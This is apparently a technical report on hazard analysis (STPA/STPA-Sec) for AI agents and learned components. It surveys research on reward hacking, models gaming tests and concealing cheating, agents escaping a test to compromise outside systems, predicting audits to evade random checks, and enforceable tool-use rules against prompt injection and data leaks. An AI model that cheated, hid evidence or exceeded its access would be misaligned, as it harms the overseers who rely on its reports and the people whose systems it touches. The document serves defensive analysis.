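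However, a model can adapt without a motive. Developers sometimes add a monitor to training that penalises any cheating it detects. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including undetected cheating. Bacteria become resistant to a drug by a similar process, without intending to. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they remove after training. This worked in their experiments, which covered only small models and simple monitors.

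The choice between "adversary" and "fault" is too narrow, because training can produce faults that are adapted to the safeguards. Whether a cause responds to the safeguard matters more to the analyst than whether the model has anything like a wish to defeat it.

There is also evidence that models behave differently in tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes transcripts in which models recognised an experiment as a test and gave the answer they expected the evaluators to reward. The transcripts were picked by hand, so they show that this happens but not how often. Behaving differently in a test also doesn't prove that a model has its own objective. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software recognised a laboratory test, because engineers had designed the software to deceive.

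The conclusion about feedback is better supported than the claims about motive. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat some of the time, unprompted. When the evaluators asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI does not infer that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules. But an operator who relies on a model's own account will be misinformed either way.

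Unreliable feedback is easier to deal with than feedback that depends on whether the model expects to be checked. Suppose a fault spoils 2 per cent of a model's outputs. If people check 200 outputs at random, the chance that they see no bad ones is less than 2 per cent. But if the model can predict which outputs people will check and behaves well on those, even 20,000 checks would find nothing.

An analyst should therefore ask what the model can learn about the checks and whether it can alter the evidence. Gans and Holden (2026) reach a similar view from the economics of law enforcement in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their mathematical model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and no agent can learn in advance which audits will take place. If an agent can erase the evidence, the developer has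 to make misconduct less rewarding or concealment harder.

Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents coordinating over several days on a message board that nobody had authorized. According to Gans and Holden, the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and much of their response was concealment. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents had inferred it from a published description of the test, so an analyst can't assume that a model reacts only to the monitors on the diagram.

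### What each choice puts on the diagram

When an outsider hijacks an agent, the analyst adds an unplanned controller below the agent in the control structure diagram. When there is no outsider, the analyst adds no new box and changes only which arrows leave the model.

| Recorded cause | The model on the diagram | Its feedback to operators |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed control algorithm | A controller with a wrong rule or goal | May be wrong, but not because of who is checking |
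| Insider threat | The same controller, with added arrows to every log, monitor and test that it can influence | May be whatever keeps the operators from intervening |
| Both | The same controller and the added arrows, with two loss scenarios for each unsafe control action | Useful for finding and repairing faults, but not sufficient to show that the model is safe |

To analyze a flawed algorithm in the build cache example, the analyst needs only two arrows in the diagram, one from the agent to the files and one carrying the agent's report to the user. To treat the agent as a possible insider, the analyst also asks whether it can edit the record of deletions. If it can, that record, which is the operators' second source of information, also passes through the agent, and the diagram should show this.

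It is usually better to record both causes. The flawed-algorithm scenario leads someone to repair the training or instructions that produced the behaviour. The insider scenario keeps the system safe if that repair fails or only teaches the model to hide the behaviour. Recording both takes more scenarios and monitoring, and some of that effort is wasted on simple systems. For example, a network that sorts photographs and can't reach any log gains almost nothing from an insider scenario. A sensible rule is to add one wherever the model can influence what its operators see, since an analyst can establish a model's access far more easily than its motives.

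Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The operators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An analyst could end the causal analysis there and attribute the incidents to a false process model that came from the operators' own statement.

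Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers the first three cases and a separate one that AISI had reported, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. TechSpot reports that one model carried on after recognising that a system was probably real, while another stopped once it had concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. Both had received the same false information, so it can't fully explain the difference. Recording both kinds of cause matters because Anthropic could otherwise have repaired the network and left the models as they were, or addressed the models' behaviour when the next test might still have had an open connection.

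### Goals in the study of loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which uses STAMP and STPA to sort out what people mean by losing control of AI. Some researchers mean the sudden escape of a very powerful system, and others mean a gradual slide into dependence. The paper treats control as lost when a system no longer stays within its safety constraints, which covers both meanings. It uses plain STPA rather than STPA-Sec.

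Its framework consists of a simple control loop and a table of prompts. In the loop, a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. The human can update the AI, restrict it or shut it down. A hazard can arise either because the human gives an unsafe command or because the process fails to carry out a safe one properly. The analyst traces the hazard back to the command, then to a cause, and then to the characteristic of AI behind that cause, such as deception or the ability to recognise a test.

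| Part of the loop | Causes of lost control |
|---|---|
| The human's decision rule | Constraints are missing or out of date; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax safeguards after a lucky period; they act too slowly |
| The human's process model | People misjudge the AI's goals or abilities, or don't know that it can recognise tests; they miss a change in conditions |
| The controlled process, including the AI | The AI pursues only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently or has others; it declines a command because it understands the situation better |
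| Actuators and sensors | The AI rejects a genuine command by claiming that the sender is an impostor; feedback is false, missing or late |

The AI's goals appear as a false belief in the human's process model, a command that the AI does not carry out, and feedback that the AI has falsified, rather than as a separate box. This is practical because the analyst only has to ask what would happen if the human were wrong about the AI's goals, without having to prove that the AI has unwanted ones.

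The labels can lead an analyst to the wrong remedy, though. One row describes an AI that complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals, and classifies this as a failure of the controller's process model. Better testing, the remedy this classification suggests, may not catch the problem, because in another scenario from the same study an AI behaves well during tests and pursues its own objectives when detection is unlikely. An analyst using the table should follow the scenario through to the feedback row as well.

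Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chats and flags planned bombings. People check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the agent predicts which chats they will sample and follows its instructions only for those, which defeats random checks, as described above. In another, developers trained the agent to value privacy, so it withholds flags that would identify people. The agency misses the bomb in both scenarios, though few people would call the second agent malicious.

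In a third scenario, the controller orders the agent to flag every use of a certain term, and the agent doesn't comply because the false alarms would overwhelm the human reviewers. The controller may then force the order through, making a missed threat more likely. Acting against operators is therefore not a hazard in itself. The description of an unsafe control action should specify the dangerous situation, as the *Handbook* requires, and not just that the agent ignored an order.

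The study answers only part of the question for an agent with tools. It leaves out AI that acts as an automated controller, the role of every learned controller in the earlier examples. It includes "control-subverting" people and agents in one diagram but excludes them from the analysis, and it covers only systems already in operation. Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary. They found the framework straightforward to apply, but they invented the case and did not compare the results with another method's. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied plain STPA to an advanced AI deployment and concluded that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss.

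### What cheating rates show about objectives

Gray Swan's figures are strong evidence that agents act against their operators' intentions without an attacker. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or does something outside its permitted limits. Gray Swan reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model can therefore change the cheating rate nearly eightyfold, which makes it an important control action for the system's buyer.

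An average cheating rate doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model could reach 8.0 per cent by cheating every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The first pattern would suggest a specific weakness that an analyst could design around, while the second would suggest a more general problem.

Cheating rates depend on the situation as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted raised the rate on a new problem to 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. A single cheating rate for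 a model therefore can't describe a fixed objective. For a team of agents, the analyst should treat the shared record of past work as a path by which cheating spreads.

Some measured cheating may come from ambiguous instructions. In a chess test whose instructions said the model was being evaluated on "your ability", GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang (2026, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*) added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the behaviour has gone. But if the model still used the engine half the time, five attempts without it would occur only 3 per cent of the time, so the wording clearly mattered. Ambiguity doesn't explain why the model never disclosed its engine use in its final output.

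A low rate is no better as evidence of good objectives. A model that serves its developer and a model that serves its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest, and calculated

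*gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when it rewards honesty*

A model that cares only about its developer's wishes should not side with the grader. The subjects were copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The early copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time under one belief about what the grader would reward and 24 per cent under the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. The late copy's rates were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points, so its apparent honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

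This is much better evidence about objectives than a cheating rate, because it shows which aim the behaviour follows when two conflict. But the late copy was not a released product, the results hold only for the tasks tested, and the measure doesn't distinguish between treating reward as an end and treating it as a means to something else. Of the four causes in the table, the evidence supports gaming that persists across tasks, but not a plan to harm anyone.

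*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Højmark and colleagues provide some support for this view. In their tests, an open OpenAI model trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version, so cheating on small tasks can evidently accompany a broader tendency. But a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier relative of Gray Swan's best performer took unsanctioned actions more often than previous OpenAI models. The Gray Swan and AISI results concern different versions and tests, so neither predicts the other.

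An analyst can still use a cheating rate to estimate how often safeguards outside the model will have to work. At 0.8 per cent, the best score in the benchmark, an agent that carries out 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's each day would cheat about eight times. That score does not justify deleting the insider scenario for an agent that can edit its own logs.

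## Turning loss scenarios into enforceable constraints

An insider scenario has to be turned into a rule that the system must follow before the analysis can protect anyone. In STPA, engineers usually write that rule by negating an unsafe control action. This works well for Autobrake, but when the controller is a trained model, it often produces a rule that nobody can enforce or test.

### Negating an unsafe control action

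Leveson and Thomas build each unsafe control action from five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the situation and the hazard it leads to. One of their examples is "Autobrake provides the brake command during a normal takeoff". To get a constraint, the analyst reverses the type and keeps the controller, command and situation, so Autobrake must not provide the brake command during a normal takeoff. Thomas (2020) gives a template for this in *STPA Introduction*, and another for missing commands, in which the controller must give a certain command in a certain situation.

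The constraint is usable because it specifies the situation. If the analyst had written "Autobrake brakes, resulting in a collision", the negation would be that braking must not result in a collision, and a programmer couldn't tell from that when to withhold the command.

A programmer can implement the takeoff rule because Autobrake acts on a few signals. If it used three yes-or-no signals, a tester could try all eight combinations.

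For a learned cruise control, the same negation gives "the car must not accelerate while a vehicle is 20 metres ahead". This is the right goal, but an adversarial input can falsify the car's estimate of the gap. Negating this cause gives "the model shall not be deceived". No tester can check that rule fully, because even for small colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. Testing a random sample estimates how often the model is wrong on similar pictures, but an attacker looks for a picture unlike them.

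A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that anyone could guarantee such a rule for language models. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of what a finite set of axioms can prove, to the guardrails on AI systems. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof does not provide a method for finding prompts that defeat the guardrails, and it does not cover camera images.

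Vassilev also told NIST that for any defence built around an AI system, there may be a prompt that defeats it. This is too pessimistic for designers, because an agent without an email tool can't send an email, whatever it reads. His warning matters most for defences that depend on judging whether text is acceptable.

Designers can avoid relying on that judgement in three ways. They can constrain what the model receives, so fewer deceptive inputs reach it. They can constrain what its commands may do, so a deceived model causes less harm. Or they can require a measured level of robustness, such as a maximum success rate for a specified kind of attack, and plan for the attacks that still succeed.

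### Controllers for a hiking app

One sample constraint in Hong and colleagues' 2025 study of the hiking app is that a machine-learning system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does. Nobody can guarantee that a language model won't produce faulty information, and warning the user requires something that can recognise it. The study therefore designs controllers around the model, such as monitors, alerts and people with defined duties.

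With GPT-4o's help, Hong and colleagues listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and trail managers, and turned what each one values into 145 losses. Generating a long list of hazards from these losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. For each hazard they considered, they looked for controllers that would prevent it, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the loss. This gave 10 to 15 ideas per hazard, many of them impractical, and people chose among them.

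They worked through three hazards: poor personalisation, no central dashboard for monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They then applied the last two steps of STPA to the new controllers and found that nothing in their own monitoring ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard, notice a problem, or keep looking after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false ones, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

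This second pass is the most useful part of the study for security because attackers can target a safeguard just as they can target any other controller, for example by deliberately triggering false alerts.

The study is a position paper, and the revised app was not built or tested. The study also sets aside the hazard most likely to injure someone, which is that the app recommends trails in dangerous conditions. A constraint on the app's output would suit this hazard: software must remove any trail on the park authority's closure list before the user sees the recommendations. A tester could check this by marking a trail as closed and then asking for it in a hundred different ways.

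### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, by Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), starts from losses and derives rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

A user adds an appointment for noon the next day to be treated for a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. With no attacker involved, the agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

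Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and invert each value to get a loss. They then ask which system behaviour could cause the loss, decide whether the loss is important enough to address, and write a requirement. Finally, they refine the requirement into a specification that software can check.

| | Privacy | Timely communication |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | The user | The other attendees |
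| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Notifications contain only the event's essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change |
| Specification | An event's details are private to people who are not attending it; anything derived from them is at least as private; no email may contain data that is private to its recipient | An email to every attendee directly follows each change |

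The privacy requirement depends on what counts as private, which a model would have to judge and could get wrong. The specification replaces that judgement with a check of whether the recipient is on the event's attendee list. This is an *information-flow* rule, which restricts where data may go. The other specification is an *ordering* rule, which sets which tool calls must follow others. In STPA's terms, the first rule prevents a command from being given in a hazardous situation, and the second prevents a needed command from being left out.

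The ordering rule replaces "promptly" with "next", so an agent that changed the meeting, waited a day and then sent the emails would still comply. The analyst would have to add a time limit, as in the *Handbook*'s braking constraints.

### When the two rules conflict

The information-flow rule is stricter than it looks. The agent has read both events by the time it writes to Bob, and nobody can tell from the model's weights which event influenced which sentence. The cautious assumption is that both did. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes working prototypes of similar rules, calculates who may read a derived text by keeping only the people who could read every source:

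*readers of the email = {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}*

The symbol ∩ means the names that appear in both lists. Bob isn't on both, so the software must stop the email even if the only information in it is that the meeting has moved to 3 p.m. But the ordering rule requires that email to be sent.

Doshi and colleagues give designers four tiers of enforcement for balancing such demands.

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
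|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses a flow of data or a tool call | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | Insists on a tool call | Each change needs one email per attendee |
| Allow | Lets a call through without asking | The first notification to each attendee needs no approval |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

The designer could block all emails after the agent has listed events, but then nobody would hear about the moved meeting. A better option is to hide the appointment's details from the model before it writes the email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Fides that can selectively hide information in this way. The designer could also allow emails based on an approved template, with software filling in the meeting's title and new time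 from the calendar so that the model could not add a reason.

The example contains no attacker, but an STPA-Sec analyst would ask how an attacker could use the rules. If the tool that changes events can also change the attendee list, an attacker who hijacks the agent could add their own address to the medical appointment. The rules would then no longer treat the details as private from the attacker, and the ordering rule would require the agent to email that address. Adding an attendee therefore needs its own row in the table of unsafe control actions, and probably the user's confirmation.

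### Labels and the check in Alloy

Software can enforce these rules only if it knows which data is private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol should have to supply labels for three things:

- what the tool can do, such as reading or writing;
- whether its data is confidential;
- whether its output is verified or untrusted.

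Software outside the model would intercept each tool call and compare the labels. If the data is labeled "private" and the tool can write to the outside world, the software would block the call. If a label is "unsure", it would ask the user.

Doshi and colleagues tested the logic of this design in Alloy, a language for describing a system precisely and searching for cases that break a stated property. They described the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy then searched every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence that put private data in an external email. After the rules were added, it found no leaks but still found useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants.

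The result supports the design, but within narrow limits. The search would miss any leak that needs a longer sequence than it allowed. Alloy checked a description of an agent rather than a running agent, and the description assumed that the labels were true. The hazard analysis used an abridged form of plain STPA, going from losses to requirements without a table of unsafe control actions. Building that table would have raised questions about timing, such as what happens if the agent sends the emails before the calendar has accepted the change.

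The labels are the weakest assumption. The Model Context Protocol already lets a tool's supplier declare, for example, that the tool only reads data. In a March 2026 post, its maintainers warn that these declarations are only hints, because a server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They recommend network controls or isolation where a guarantee is needed. A proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft then. It is absent from the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 2026, so such labels are apparently not yet part of the standard.

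A company can vouch for labels on its own tools. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Once an agent has read both kinds, a rule stops it from posting publicly. This rule would have blocked the salary leak described earlier. It also allows work across two private repositories, which Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session forbids. The prototype in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and covers only some tools. Its labels also assume that employees put only trustworthy content in private repositories, so if someone pastes in a stranger's bug report, any instruction hidden in it is labeled trusted.

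### Rules on running agents

Doshi and colleagues planned to build software that enforces the labels. The same group's next study, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), tested enforced rules, mostly simpler ones, on running agents. It first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61 per cent stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour, and another 24 per cent stated only broad goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, with "unsafe" left undefined.

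They then examined the rules for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no rules, so a language model wrote 50. The group's automated STPA tool, from the 2025 study, produced 5,138 more candidates, which the researchers sampled and condensed to 38.

Of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behaviour, ordinary software could enforce 93, or 74 per cent. Only five of the 93 needed information-flow or ordering rules like those for the calendar; the rest needed simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the passenger before cancelling it. The enforceable share was 86 per cent for the airline and car agents combined but only 60 per cent for the medical agent, which also accounted for all five of the harder rules. The benchmarks may therefore understate how often a thorough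 hazard analysis leads to rules that are difficult to enforce.

The requirements that software could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, some fixed procedures, and common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking. Hong, She and colleagues suggest the cruder substitute of blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that, but the tools will stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

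In the experiments, every agent received the full rules in its instructions. The table compares agents that had only those instructions with agents whose tools also enforced the rules.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
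| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With enforcement, no run broke these rules, as expected, because the software rejects every call that fails a check. Enforcement also did not reduce the number of completed tasks. When the software blocked a call, it returned the reason, and the agent could often find a permitted way to finish. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically significant, but those for the airline agent are not, and the gain with GPT-5 is one task out of 50. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably break fewer rules without enforcement.

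The medical tests also give some evidence on narrow tools. GPT-5 broke a rule in 39 per cent of ordinary runs when it had two general tools for sending web requests, and in 23 per cent when it had eight specific tools instead. The specific tools slightly lowered task completion, from 64 to 59 per cent, but adding the enforced rules raised completion to 67 per cent.

The zero is weaker evidence for security because the airline's cancellation tool checks who owns a ticket by comparing the owner with a passenger number that the model supplies. A caller who persuades the model to enter the owner's number passes the check. The software should take the number from the caller's login, which the model can't change. The study also didn't test instructions hidden in a tool's output, because the manipulative users in the medical test spoke to the agent directly.

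### Three constraints for one forklift

A perception system needs the same kind of rules. Suppose a driverless forklift moves through a warehouse at 2 metres per second and uses a camera network to detect people. An attacker has supplied the site with jackets whose printed pattern prevents the network from detecting the wearer. The unsafe control action is "the forklift keeps driving while a person is in its path and within its stopping distance". With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the earlier formula for cars gives a stopping distance of 1.6 metres.

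| What the rule constrains | Constraint | Test | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The gate to the driving area opens only for people in plain coats from the site's own stock, each with a radio tag | Testers try to enter 100 times without a tagged coat, and the gate stays shut every time | Someone tampers with the stock, or takes the coat off inside |
| What its commands may do | A laser scanner wired to the brakes stops the forklift for any solid object within 2 metres in its path, whatever the network reports | With the camera network switched off, a fully loaded forklift stops before touching a dummy in 100 runs out of 100 | Someone blinds the scanner, or a person steps out less than 1.6 metres ahead |
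| How robust the model is | The network detects a person at 5 metres in 300 runs out of 300, wearing patterns that an outside team had a week to design against that version | The team repeats the runs for every new version | An attacker has more skill or time than the team |

All three constraints are testable, but they aren't equally strong. The scanner test doesn't depend on which pattern the attacker prints, so its result remains valid when somebody invents a better one. The robustness test provides much weaker evidence. A network that missed 1 per cent of such patterns would still pass 300 independent runs about one time in 20, and the result applies only to patterns as good as that team's. NIST advises continually searching for new attacks and updating the defences, which amounts to repeating the robustness test indefinitely.

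The scanner works because stopping is a nearly always safe command for a forklift. A network that looks for cancer in tissue samples has no such command, since a false "cancer" and a false "no cancer" can both harm the patient. Its designer has to rely more on controlling who can alter the images, on measured robustness, and on a second reader who does not see the network's answer first.

### What the rules cost

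Every constraint on commands removes something the system could have done. The forklift will stop for empty boxes, and the calendar agent can't explain to Bob why the meeting moved. Doshi and colleagues accept this trade-off and argue that autonomy should be a deliberate design choice. A developer decides which actions the agent may take alone, based on how bad the possible loss is, and the software asks the user only when an action could cause a loss. They add that in some high-stakes settings, the right choice may be to use no agent.

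The choice matters because it changes how many approval requests the user sees. Suppose the calendar agent resolves 15 clashes a day and each affected meeting has four other attendees. If every email needs approval, the user sees 60 requests a day and will soon approve them without reading. If software fills in a template instead, the user might see none. Microsoft likewise argues that human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant over time.

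People also differ in how much agent autonomy they will give up. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction, while large companies want more detailed labels than the protocol offers. About 17 per cent of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

The reply is persuasive when the person who chooses also bears the loss. But a developer who lets the calendar agent write freely to colleagues risks the user's medical privacy, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. The developer can correct this by returning to the list of stakeholders from the start of the analysis when assigning actions to tiers, and asking who would bear the loss if an action marked "allow" caused harm.

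The approach also requires somebody to know the agent's job in advance. Doshi and colleagues restrict it to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. The review of benchmarks found that none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, which supports their reasoning. For someone who wants a general assistant, the main deliberate choice is which accounts to connect to it.

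## How STPA-Sec compares with STRIDE, attack trees and threat catalogues

The constraints on the forklift and the calendar agent came from the losses they were meant to prevent. Most security teams would have started from something else, such as a data-flow diagram (STRIDE), an attacker's goal (attack trees) or a list of known attacks (threat catalogues). Each starting point reveals different problems in the same system, and researchers have adapted all of these methods to machine learning.

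### Four starting points

**STRIDE**, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in 1999, starts from data flows. The analyst draws the people, programs and data stores in a system and the data that passes between them, then marks the *trust boundaries* where data enters a more trusted area. At each point, the analyst considers six threats, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Threat | What the attacker does |
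|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone or something else |
| Tampering | Changes data or code |
| Repudiation | Denies an action, or removes the evidence of it |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data that should stay secret |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that belong to someone else |

**Attack trees** start from an attacker's goal. "Read the manager's email" might branch into "steal the password" or "use the manager's phone", and the second branch might require both taking the phone and knowing its code. The analyst keeps dividing the branches until each ends in a step that somebody could carry out. Altawairqi and Maarek's attack-defence trees add countermeasures.

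**Threat catalogues** start from techniques that people have already used or demonstrated. MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on AI and groups them by purpose, such as getting into a system or stealing data. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) counted 58 techniques under 14 purposes, with six specific to language models. The software security community OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, headed by prompt injection. The analyst goes through a catalogue and decides which entries apply.

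STPA-Sec starts from losses and works towards the commands that could cause them. It is the only one of the four approaches that begins with what the owners want to protect rather than with an attack or a component.

### Two methods on one object classifier

In a University of Michigan dissertation, Ghosh applied STRIDE and STPA-Sec to the same learned component, the program that identifies objects in a self-driving car's camera images.

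The first analysis followed ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle security standard, and began with a list of seven assets, from the camera's view to the classifier's code. Ghosh judged that repudiation and elevation of privilege did not apply to them. The other four STRIDE categories produced 23 threats. Ghosh then scored a sample of the threats with

*risk = 1 + impact × feasibility*

Both factors run from 0 to 2. A sticker on the camera lens is easy to apply and could lead to someone's death, so it scores 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the maximum.

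Ghosh rated feasibility by adding up points for the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack needs, so a higher total means a more difficult attack. Blinding the camera with lens flare from a distance received 34 points. The dissertation defines 25 points or more as "very low" feasibility, but its table rates this attack "medium", which raises the risk score from 1 to 4. Ghosh describes the ratings as examples, so the error does little harm to the comparison, but readers couldn't detect it from the risk score alone.

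For the STPA-Sec analysis, Ghosh listed losses ranging from death to lower vehicle sales. Ghosh also listed three hazards: the car might not avoid an object in its path, it might react to an object that is absent or unimportant, or details of its design might leak. Ghosh then examined the classifier, the camera and the objects around the car, and considered how information for each could reach the wrong recipient, have the wrong content, arrive at the wrong time or not arrive at all. The published examples include 11 such problems and 27 possible causes.

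| | STRIDE under ISO/SAE 21434 | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| Objects around the car | Not among the seven assets | Tape or paint on an object, projected images, adversarial pictures |
| Timing | Denial of service | Late, early and replayed results |
| Privacy | Sensitive camera images become public | No privacy loss on the list |
| Risk | Numerical scores | None |

The first row matters most for learned perception. Tape on a road sign appears in the first analysis, but only as an example of an easy attack. The sign belongs to the road authority, so a method that starts from the carmaker's assets doesn't naturally include it. The privacy loss is missing because the analyst left it out, not because of a limit in STPA-Sec.

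The same analyst did both analyses, so an idea from the first could easily have carried over to the second. Ghosh also replaced unsafe control actions with "unsecure elements", which makes the second analysis more like a search through components than like ordinary STPA-Sec. An ordinary analysis would have started from a problem with a command, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian, and might then have led to a constraint on the brakes or a second sensor. The dissertation is therefore better evidence about where to draw a system's boundary than about the value of analysing commands.

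Ghosh's proposed combination uses STPA-Sec to find causes, sorts them into STRIDE's categories, and rates them by the standard's method. It counts the model's measured robustness as part of an attack's feasibility and changes the formula to

*risk = (1 + impact × feasibility) / (1 + controllability + detectability)*

The two new terms also run from 0 to 2. An attack that scored 5 would drop to 1 if the car could easily detect it and limit its effects. The first formula did not account for these safeguards. However, an attacker who knows the detector will choose an attack that it misses, so an analyst should rate detectability using attacks made to evade the detector.

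### Two comparisons without a learned component

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compares the three methods on the systems that control a ship's engine and ballast. CORAS uses diagrams that connect threats to the assets they could damage. STPA-Sec found 17 unsafe control actions and covered design errors and human mistakes as well as attacks. It could show that a compromised engine controller was dangerous, but not how someone would compromise it. STRIDE identified attacks on each component. The analysts noted some physical effects, such as a ship losing its balance, but STRIDE's categories do not cover safety risks such as accidents that involve no attacker.

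The count of 17 is too high because three of the entries differ only in whether a person, a broken part or a hacker compromised the engine controller. Under the *Handbook*'s rules, these are three causes of one unsafe control action, so the count is a poor measure of how much STPA-Sec found.

*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) makes a cleaner comparison with an attack tree. It examines software updates for cars, for which the earlier EVITA project had published a tree with ten attack methods. Each of the ten methods corresponded to at least one loss scenario from the STPA-based analysis, and some loss scenarios had no counterpart in the tree. However, the later analysts could have used the tree as a guide, and the extra scenarios are useful only if they are realistic.

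### STRIDE for trained models

Each STRIDE threat violates a security property; tampering, for example, violates integrity. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) redefines these properties for machine learning. A model is available only if it gives useful answers, clearly different from random noise, so a content filter that poisoning has made useless counts as unavailable even if it responds instantly. A model is confidential if an observer learns no more about a training record than if the developer had replaced that record with a random one.

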